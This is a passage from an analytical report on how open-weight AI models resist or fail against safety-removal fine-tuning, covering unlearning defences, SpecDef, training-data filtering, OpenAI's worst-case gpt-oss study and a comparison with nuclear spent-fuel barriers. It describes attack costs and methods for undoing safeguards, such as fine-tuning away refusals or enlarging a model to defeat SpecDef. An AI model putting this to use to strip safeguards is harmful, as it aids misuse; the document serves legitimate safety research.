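Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method trains against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied attacks might produce resistance that generalises better. But attacks can differ in their data, length, software and settings, and in whether they use fine-tuning at all, so no developer can train against every combination. It is also possible that broader training would only change which attacks are difficult. RMU and circuit breaking do not train against fine-tuning attacks, and they fail sooner than TAR, which does. A poor choice of training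 attacks can therefore explain the particular ways in which stronger defences break, but not the general weakness.

### Undoing costs far less than making

The data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues gives figures for both sides of the comparison. They trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main stage of pretraining and 50 billion in a final stage with more specialised text. Their largest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats:

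305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about one part in 1,800

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and was far larger than needed to defeat most safeguards. Each step processed about 33,000 tokens. If a safeguard failed after 30 such steps, the attacker would have used about a million tokens, or one part in 560,000.

The ratio is probably more lopsided for leading models, whose developers pretrain on trillions of tokens. An attack of 305 million tokens would use about 1/33,000 as many tokens as a pretraining run of 10 trillion. Each token takes more computing on a larger model, but this applies to both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it does not change the ratio. However, the same number of tokens might not be enough to attack a much larger model.

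Fine-tuning costs little because the attacker starts with a model the developer has already paid to train. That model has already learned grammar, chemistry and how to follow instructions, so it needs only a small adjustment to apply that knowledge differently.

However, the same attack largely failed against the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. It was just as cheap to run on those models, but the attacker had to teach them the subject, and 305 million tokens were apparently not enough to do that well. The low cost of an attack therefore matters mainly when the knowledge is already in the weights.

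Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested one of the filtered models. At one setting, it passed 60 per cent on WMDP's biology questions after about 126 steps, though at another it was still below that mark after about 510. The scores are hard to compare with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed questions that models could guess from the answer choices alone. On the full test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. Some of the apparent relearning may have been better guessing, but the result still gives reason to doubt that resistance to 10,000 steps is a fixed property of filtered models.

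### A limit on defences that slow training down

A developer might try to slow down an attacker's training. Rosati and colleagues worked out when this is possible, then proved that a broad class of such defences cannot stop a capable attacker.

Training resembles walking downhill in a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The slope shows which way to go. The curvature, *L*, describes how quickly the slope changes, and it limits how long each stride can be. In the simplest case there is one weight, *x*, and the loss is ½*Lx*². A step with learning rate *η* then gives

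*x*(new) = (1 − *ηL*)·*x*

If the step size *η* is greater than 2/*L*, where *L* is the curvature, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. Higher curvature therefore requires smaller steps.

A real model has billions of weights, and the steepest direction limits the step size for all of them. Suppose one direction has curvature *L*, another has curvature 1, and the attacker sets *η* to the safe value 1/*L*. In the gentler direction, each step removes 1/*L* of the remaining distance. Covering nine-tenths of the initial distance takes about 230 steps if *L* is 100 and about 23,000 if *L* is 10,000.

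Better algorithms reduce the effect without removing it. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within *ε* of the lowest loss after about

√(2*Ld*²/*ε*) − 1

steps, where *d* is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. Quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles this number.

Going by the formula, a defender could increase either the distance *d* or the curvature *L*. Rosati and colleagues considered *d* unpromising because a pretrained model usually starts close to the weights that a new task needs, and earlier attempts to increase the distance had not worked. They also rejected trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, because such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and often possible to escape, so their remaining option was to increase *L*.

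They proved that the curvature is at least as large as a quantity that depends on how strongly the model's weight matrices, the tables of weights that connect one layer to the next, stretch the numbers passing through them. Their defence, SpecDef, therefore raises the curvature by increasing this stretching, and makes compensating changes to keep the model's answers the same. Large steps then make training diverge, and steps small enough to be safe are lost to rounding because the computer's precision is limited.

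Applying SpecDef to a version of gpt-oss with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds, and models' scores on general-knowledge tests stayed within a percentage point of the originals. SpecDef has two drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. It blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, and a setting that is too weak can speed up training.

The limit on its security comes from two theorems. According to the first, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without bound, while leaving the model's answers unchanged, can do so only through the weight matrices. The second puts a price on reversing this. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any of the matrices stretches its input. For any whole number *k*, an attacker can reduce

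*M* to *M*^(1/*k*)

with a model at most about *k* times as large. If the developer has pushed *M* up to a million, an attacker can bring it down to 1,000 by doubling the size of the model, to 100 by tripling it, and to 10 with a model six times as large. To make the attacker double *k*, the developer has to square *M*. The defender's effort grows much faster than the attacker's bill, which is linear in the size of the model.

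Rosati and colleagues checked this on a small model with 360 million weights, whose ordinary safety training fails within 10 steps of fine-tuning. They applied SpecDef to all of its layers, which roughly doubled its size. They then measured how much larger the model had to become before fine-tuning worked again.

| Strength of the defence | Increase in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
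| 1,000,000 | About 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | About 10 times |

At the highest strength, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This slowdown is a nuisance on a small model. On a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in size would make the attack impractical for many people, though hardly for a state. Rosati and colleagues expect such obstacles to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

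The theorems assume that the attacker understands the defence and can run the enlarged model. The proofs cover networks whose inputs are limited in size and whose functions between the weight matrices do not amplify them much. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to other common designs, including the kind that language models use, under further technical conditions. The second theorem gives only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues think an attack that takes much less effort is unlikely, but they do not rule it out.

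The paper concludes more broadly that any defence which works by lengthening harmful training is open to the same attack. This conclusion goes further than the two theorems because it relies on the paper's reasons for dismissing the other options, which come largely from experience with existing models. The distance *d* is small when a model already has most of what the attacker wants. A model that never learned the subject may start much further away, in which case data filtering would slow an attacker in a way the theorems do not rule out.

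The result also does not rule out defences that do not depend on the speed of training. Rosati and colleagues mention encryption and tying a model to particular hardware, both of which would restrict what people can do with the weights. They still see a use for slower training in preventing customers from removing safeguards by accident, since a customer with no intention of removing a safeguard would not build a model several times larger to get around the defence.

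## Does it help to leave dangerous knowledge out of training?

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training text helps because it leaves little hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover, much as there is no plutonium to extract if a reactor never made any. In the best-known experiment, filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Later results are less encouraging, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

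### The Deep Ignorance experiment

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP but were otherwise normal. Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the researchers designed a filter whose first stage needed little enough compute to run on every document.

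1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than nine documents in ten passed.
2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and cleared those it judged harmless.

The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. The "strong" filter removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage. Only in the final stage did the team add the classifier to the weak filter, which reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

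Many of the discarded documents were harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was on the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

They trained each 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch on the same number of tokens, whether or not they had filtered the data. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. Before any attack, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on multiple-choice questions. Filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. The team found no loss of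 ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the circuit-broken models could withstand. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a customer with no bad intentions might. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

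The filtered models were vulnerable to interference with their activations, which raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores when they judged answers one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the attack.

To go further than filtering, the researchers also trained models on false biology, made by having another model rewrite the dangerous documents. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

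### When someone supplies the missing information

A model that has never learned a fact can still read it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, but circuit-broken models often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. The two methods therefore protect against different things. No model they tested, including those with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

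O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but less convincing when the user needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining information from many papers, which is a common reason to consult a language model.

### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

The attack was long by the standards of earlier tests, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run would cost only about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands, but they think finding good text to train on would be harder. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which cover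 only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Nobody has measured how much real dangerous text an attacker would need.

This obstacle largely disappears where the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from prose. Biologists use these models, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins and, in the strictest version, their close relatives. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others.

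Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but stayed under $80 even for the largest model. Recovery took up to 1.4 billion tokens, more than four times as many as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, so a longer attack might have worked there too. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their tests measure only how well a model predicts proteins, so they don't show whether it would help anyone cause harm.

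### Filtering word by word

If a document about farming contains two sentences about a disease, filtering by document means either keeping those sentences or losing the farming text too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to medicine. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

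To measure the effect, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one does. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computing they had used to match their largest model with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match the one with document filtering.

Token filtering also lasted longer under fine-tuning. At the largest model size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how well the filter works. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

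Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) tried to strengthen filtering. They filtered out medical documents as usual, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed before each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
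|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with little damage to its general ability. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and a stricter token filter for that model, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. But every method failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain the larger model.

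Document filtering stopped protecting the model after 100,000 tokens of training in this study, while the models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 300 million. The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without being able to answer hard questions about them. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP, so more of it may get past a filter. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a different filter for another subject would last as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

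### Could a more capable model work out what is missing?

So far, filtering has had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins. This seems to be because an unfiltered model learns more about the subject as it grows, while a filtered one improves more slowly, so the gap between them widens.

The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through the filter. They point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Casper and colleagues say it is an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly approved.

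When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus from the protein models' training data, the models mostly got worse at those families, so they had not simply worked out the missing proteins from related ones. But permitted data could make up part of the loss. After the team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

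None of the models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion weights, and leading models are far larger. A leading model might also reconstruct missing knowledge by reasoning through a problem at length. Rathi and Radford point out that this reasoning would give monitoring systems more to detect, but that helps only if the developer runs the model.

### Behaviour that does not depend on facts

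Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In 2025, Maini and colleagues trained models on data with harmful text removed and found that they were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. Detailed facts about a virus come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of those documents. A model can learn to be rude or to follow instructions without any particular document. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

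Filtering also works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Casper and colleagues find the best evidence for it when developers remove a whole field of science, and weaker evidence when they remove a narrow topic. Computer security is particularly difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognising questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused these about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

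### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it from scratch to filter that data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explored distillation as an alternative, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

In one experiment, researchers took a small model that knew English and Korean and trained it to imitate a teacher that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same teacher. They then fine-tuned both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, whereas the second model learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. Before the fine-tuning, the two models had given nearly the same answers, so nobody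 could have told from their behaviour which one still had Korean in its weights.

In practice, a developer would not have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model. When they trained a fresh student to copy its outputs, the student mostly did not pick up the suppressed knowledge. This worked with three unlearning methods, though less well when the unlearning had been poor.

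Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*)·*θ* + *α*·*β*·*N*

where *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the strength of the noise and *α* sets how much of the old model to replace. A higher *α* gives more resistance but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. Developers needed to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. These results come from languages and arithmetic in models with about 100 million weights, so they show little about the cost or strength of the method on a leading model.

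### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the unwanted subject but try to confine that knowledge to a small, reserved part of the network. When the training program reaches a document labelled as dangerous, it updates only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

They tested this method on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, to restore the model's performance on biology. It also took 350 steps after strict data filtering, 325 after weaker filtering and 50 after RMU. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent.

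Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change that part too. In a smaller experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

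965,000 / 144 million ≈ 0.7 per cent

A filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects and larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With four modules to keep or delete, one training run can yield 16 versions of a model. A company could give the complete version to vetted researchers and publish the weights of a version without the dangerous modules.

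In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the data. It worked better than filtering when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. On the subjects they had tried to remove, their model then performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Their model therefore still retained considerable knowledge of those subjects.

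Their fine-tuning test was also mild, at about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They do not yet know whether the later training that turns a base model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful ones may be impossible to separate by any method.

### What developers have done

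Many developers already filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples among language models, and say filtering has become the preferred safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

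Outsiders can rarely judge how well filtering works. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that missing details still made comparisons difficult. They also cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that the filtering for gpt-oss had been ineffective.

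## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for the barriers themselves. In both fields, intrinsic barriers hinder weak adversaries more than strong ones, and supporters have often overstated what the barriers can do. The comparison fails once someone gets past a barrier. A state that has reprocessed one batch of spent fuel has to repeat the work for the next batch, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards can share the altered model with everyone with almost no effort.

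The table compares spent fuel with a model whose safeguards the developer added after pretraining. If the developer filtered the training data instead, the attacker has more work, because they have to teach the model the missing subject.

| Point of comparison | Spent fuel | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reach the danger | Chemical treatment in a shielded plant | Fine-tuning, often for only a few dozen steps |
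| Cost | A plant, then more work for every batch | Often tens of dollars, paid once |
| Copying a success | Impossible, because more plutonium takes more fuel | Easy for anyone who has the altered model |
| Detectable signs | Heat, radiation, chemical traces and missing fuel | Almost none on a private computer |
| Change over time | Radiation fades over decades, while the plutonium remains | The weights stay the same, while attacks improve and computing gets cheaper |
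| Adversaries it hinders most | Thieves and small groups | Careless or unskilled users, until someone shares an altered copy |
| Remaining extrinsic barriers | Guards, accounting and IAEA inspection | Rules on hosting sites, and obstacles outside the model, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials |

### One success is enough

A state that owns a reprocessing plant still needs spent fuel to process. Spent fuel contains 11 to 12 kg of plutonium per tonne, so one IAEA significant quantity takes about 700 kg of fuel, and ten take about seven tonnes. If the state gives some of its plutonium to an ally, it has less left. These limits don't apply to an altered AI model, because it can be copied. If the fine-tuning costs $50 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is half a cent per person, and the attacker still has the model.

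*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the advanced chips used to train AI models with uranium, since both are hard to produce and governments could regulate both. But it acknowledges that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. The closest may be weapon design information, which people can also copy and share freely. That information was often not enough for a country to get a weapon. A model that explains how to make a pathogen may likewise be of limited use to someone without the materials, equipment and practical skill. These barriers offer less protection against cyberattacks, because software can carry out much of the attack.

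Copying also changes which adversaries a barrier stops. The National Academy's panel on the spent fuel standard could rate each barrier separately for states and for thieves, because a state's success did not help the thieves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams who can rework a whole system, and the best-resourced actors, who are comparable to the original developer. A safeguard that only the best-resourced actors can defeat stops protecting against the other groups once one of those actors shares an altered copy.

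A model's size still offers some protection. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. So although an altered copy of a very large model is free to download, it may be expensive to use.

### What inspectors can see

A reprocessing plant is a large industrial site, and its heat, radiation and chemical traces can reveal it. IAEA inspectors can also check declared material directly. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that they count centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), measure isotope proportions and look for traces of nuclear material. They can do this without being able to build a weapon themselves. People who test AI models have a harder task, because a test can show that a model has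 a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even a perfect test before release would not show what people do with the model after downloading it.

Tse and colleagues see the websites that distribute models as one of the main places where control is still possible. These sites can monitor uploads and ask users to identify themselves. Researchers are also developing ways to mark a model's weights, or to work out which original an altered model came from. People can defeat these methods with some effort, and restrictions in the original licence often disappear when users upload their own versions. These measures may help to trace public copies but do little about private ones.

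Nuclear inspection has limits. Any country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. Inspectors can warn other governments but cannot make them act, whereas there may be no warning when someone alters an AI model.

### How the barriers change over time

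A model's safeguards do not decay as the radiation from spent fuel does, but they can become easier to remove as people invent new attacks and computing gets cheaper. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued, the cost of a fixed amount of computing would halve in *t* years, where

0.7^*t* = 1/2, so *t* ≈ 1.9

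After ten years, the same computing would cost about 3 per cent as much, while caesium-137 would lose only about a fifth of its radioactivity. A safeguard that relies on making attacks expensive could therefore weaken much faster than a radiation barrier.

Operators can add guards as the fuel's radiation fades, but developers cannot strengthen the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Plutonium will be nearly as useful to a weapon-maker in a century as it is today, whereas an old model may matter less as the world prepares for it. Software companies can fix the flaws it could exploit, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model may pose an acceptable risk to a well-prepared society but not to an unprepared one.

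### Where the likeness is strongest

In both fields, the strongest adversaries already have what they need to overcome the technical barriers. A state with a reprocessing plant has shielding and trained staff, and a professional AI team has training software and experience. The barriers are much harder for a terrorist group or a novice to overcome. They can therefore be worth having in AI, where developers worry particularly about models helping novices to make weapons. But the protection lasts longer in the nuclear case, because a team that removes a model's safeguards can give copies of the altered model to novices, whereas nuclear material can't be copied.

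People have also overclaimed in similar ways in both fields, from *Time* magazine's account of denatured plutonium in 1946 to the first claims for TAR in 2024. These claims often depend on an assumption readers do not notice, for example that a weapon-maker will insist on a reliable weapon or that an attacker will fine-tune the model very gently.

Preventing the danger has worked better in both fields than trying to contain it. Fewer reprocessing plants meant less separated plutonium, and filtering training data has often withstood tampering longer than safeguards added later, though its results vary. AI developers have more freedom than reactor designers, because uranium and thorium fuel inevitably produces weapons-usable material, while a language model can write software or translate a letter without detailed knowledge of virology.

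### What a safe's rating promises

Qi and colleagues hold up the 15-minute rating for safes as an example to AI developers. A buyer can tell from the rating which kind of attack it covers. The self-protection threshold for spent fuel, 100 rem per hour, is less informative because it does not show which thieves the radiation would stop, or how quickly. The US Department of Energy's newer test is closer to a safe's rating because it accounts for how long a theft would last.

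A safe's fifteen-minute rating is useful if someone will respond to a break-in within that time. A shopkeeper can choose a safe that will hold out until the police arrive and connect it to an alarm. The IAEA uses its estimates of conversion time in much the same way. But nobody interrupts an attack on a downloaded model, so a determined attacker could use a rating of 1,000 steps to estimate how long to keep going.

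Such ratings would still help customers compare safeguards and learn how much ordinary fine-tuning a model can take before it becomes unsafe. Each rating would need a date, because attacks improve while old models stay in circulation, whereas a shopkeeper can replace an outdated safe.

### Is the analogy useful?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

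Critics reply that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, it advances quickly and unpredictably, and private companies develop much of it. Experts disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, show which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works Hatz reviewed conclude that nobody could simply copy the IAEA for AI, and Hatz considers that a useful lesson.

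The most serious objection to comparing AI models with reactor fuel is that models are digital, which explains why they can be copied freely and why they are not inspected. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is weaker, because reactor fuel is also a civilian product with a dangerous component. It is still partly right, because plutonium is a single element that inspectors can weigh, while dangerous knowledge has no clear boundary with ordinary biology or programming, and specialists have not agreed on a "significant quantity" of it.

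Hatz's review also cannot show that the nuclear comparison is better than others, such as aviation or medicine, because it included only works that drew explicitly on the nuclear field and examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. It is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how often the analogy leads them to the right answer.

### OpenAI's test of its own model

In nuclear security, a protection standard can set the most protection worth adding as well as the least that is acceptable. This idea may carry over to AI. If it does, a developer achieves little by withholding a model's weights when an equally dangerous open-weight model is already public.

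Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Most tests of model safeguards assume a much weaker attacker.

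They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. They then gave it specialist training in each subject.

On one test of questions about creating biological threats, the version for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the release version would have missed this risk. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

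Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit group, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

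The specialist training had little effect in cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3 on puzzles from hacking competitions, and no model could complete the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. The altered model failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management, which a little more training on security puzzles did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. The study compared the model with other open-weight models, but it also measured it against a fixed limit, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

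Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and nobody tried training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio helped run some of the tests.

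The study supports the ceiling argument for a single release at a given time, but the argument is less stable for AI than it was for plutonium. Adding the surplus weapons plutonium to the far larger amount in civilian spent fuel would have raised the total slightly without making the existing plutonium more useful. By contrast, a more capable open-weight model immediately gives everyone a better option and becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

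### When existing models are a fair baseline

A new model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in this way. At that time, Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to weaken their protections if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, though OpenAI promised to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

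This reasoning is sound only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The first two conditions may often hold for two open-weight models, because anyone can look up test results and download either model. But one may be easier to run or fine-tune. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either alone.

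The existing model should also be permanently available. A company can withdraw a closed model, so a developer who cites one to justify publishing weights may leave the public with a danger that would otherwise have gone away. The comparison should cover what each model can do after an attacker has altered it, rather than how often each one refuses.

Even a fair comparison can let risk build up. Suppose that each new model may exceed the risk of the most dangerous one already available by a small fraction *m*. If that risk starts at *R*₀, then after *n* releases it could reach

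*R*₀·(1 + *m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 5 per cent, the risk doubles after about 15 releases, even though each developer could truthfully say it had added very little. If everyone instead measured from *R*₀, the limit would stay at 1.05·*R*₀ however many models came out. Nobody can measure the risk this precisely, but the example shows how a moving baseline lets small increases add up.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens the resulting build-up of risk to slowly heating water with a frog in it, and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before using such marginal comparisons. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method.

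One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers have not consistently said which they use. The spent fuel standard similarly compares weapons plutonium with spent fuel of a set age, so the standard does not weaken as the fuel in storage gets older.

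Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can accumulate, and want developers to review their limits periodically. But they recommend lighter checks for open-weight models that are well behind the best closed ones. If the closed models keep improving, a model with the same dangerous abilities could qualify for lighter checks a year later. Their framework includes fixed red lines, which could prevent this if developers enforce them.

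A strict fixed limit can also block the release of a model when an equally capable one is already public, which gives up the new model's benefits and may make nobody safer. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to tell whether publishing it would make matters worse, but not whether the existing risk is already too high.

### Leasing fuel and renting access to models

Nuclear suppliers have tried to share the benefits of reactors without spreading the plants that can produce weapons material. One way is to lease fuel and take it back after use, as the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership proposed. The closest equivalent in AI is hosted access to a closed model.

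Hosted access gives the developer more control than a fuel lease gives the supplier. A country that leases fuel holds it for years and could break the agreement by keeping the fuel. A customer of a hosted model never has the weights, and the developer can cut off access at any time (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

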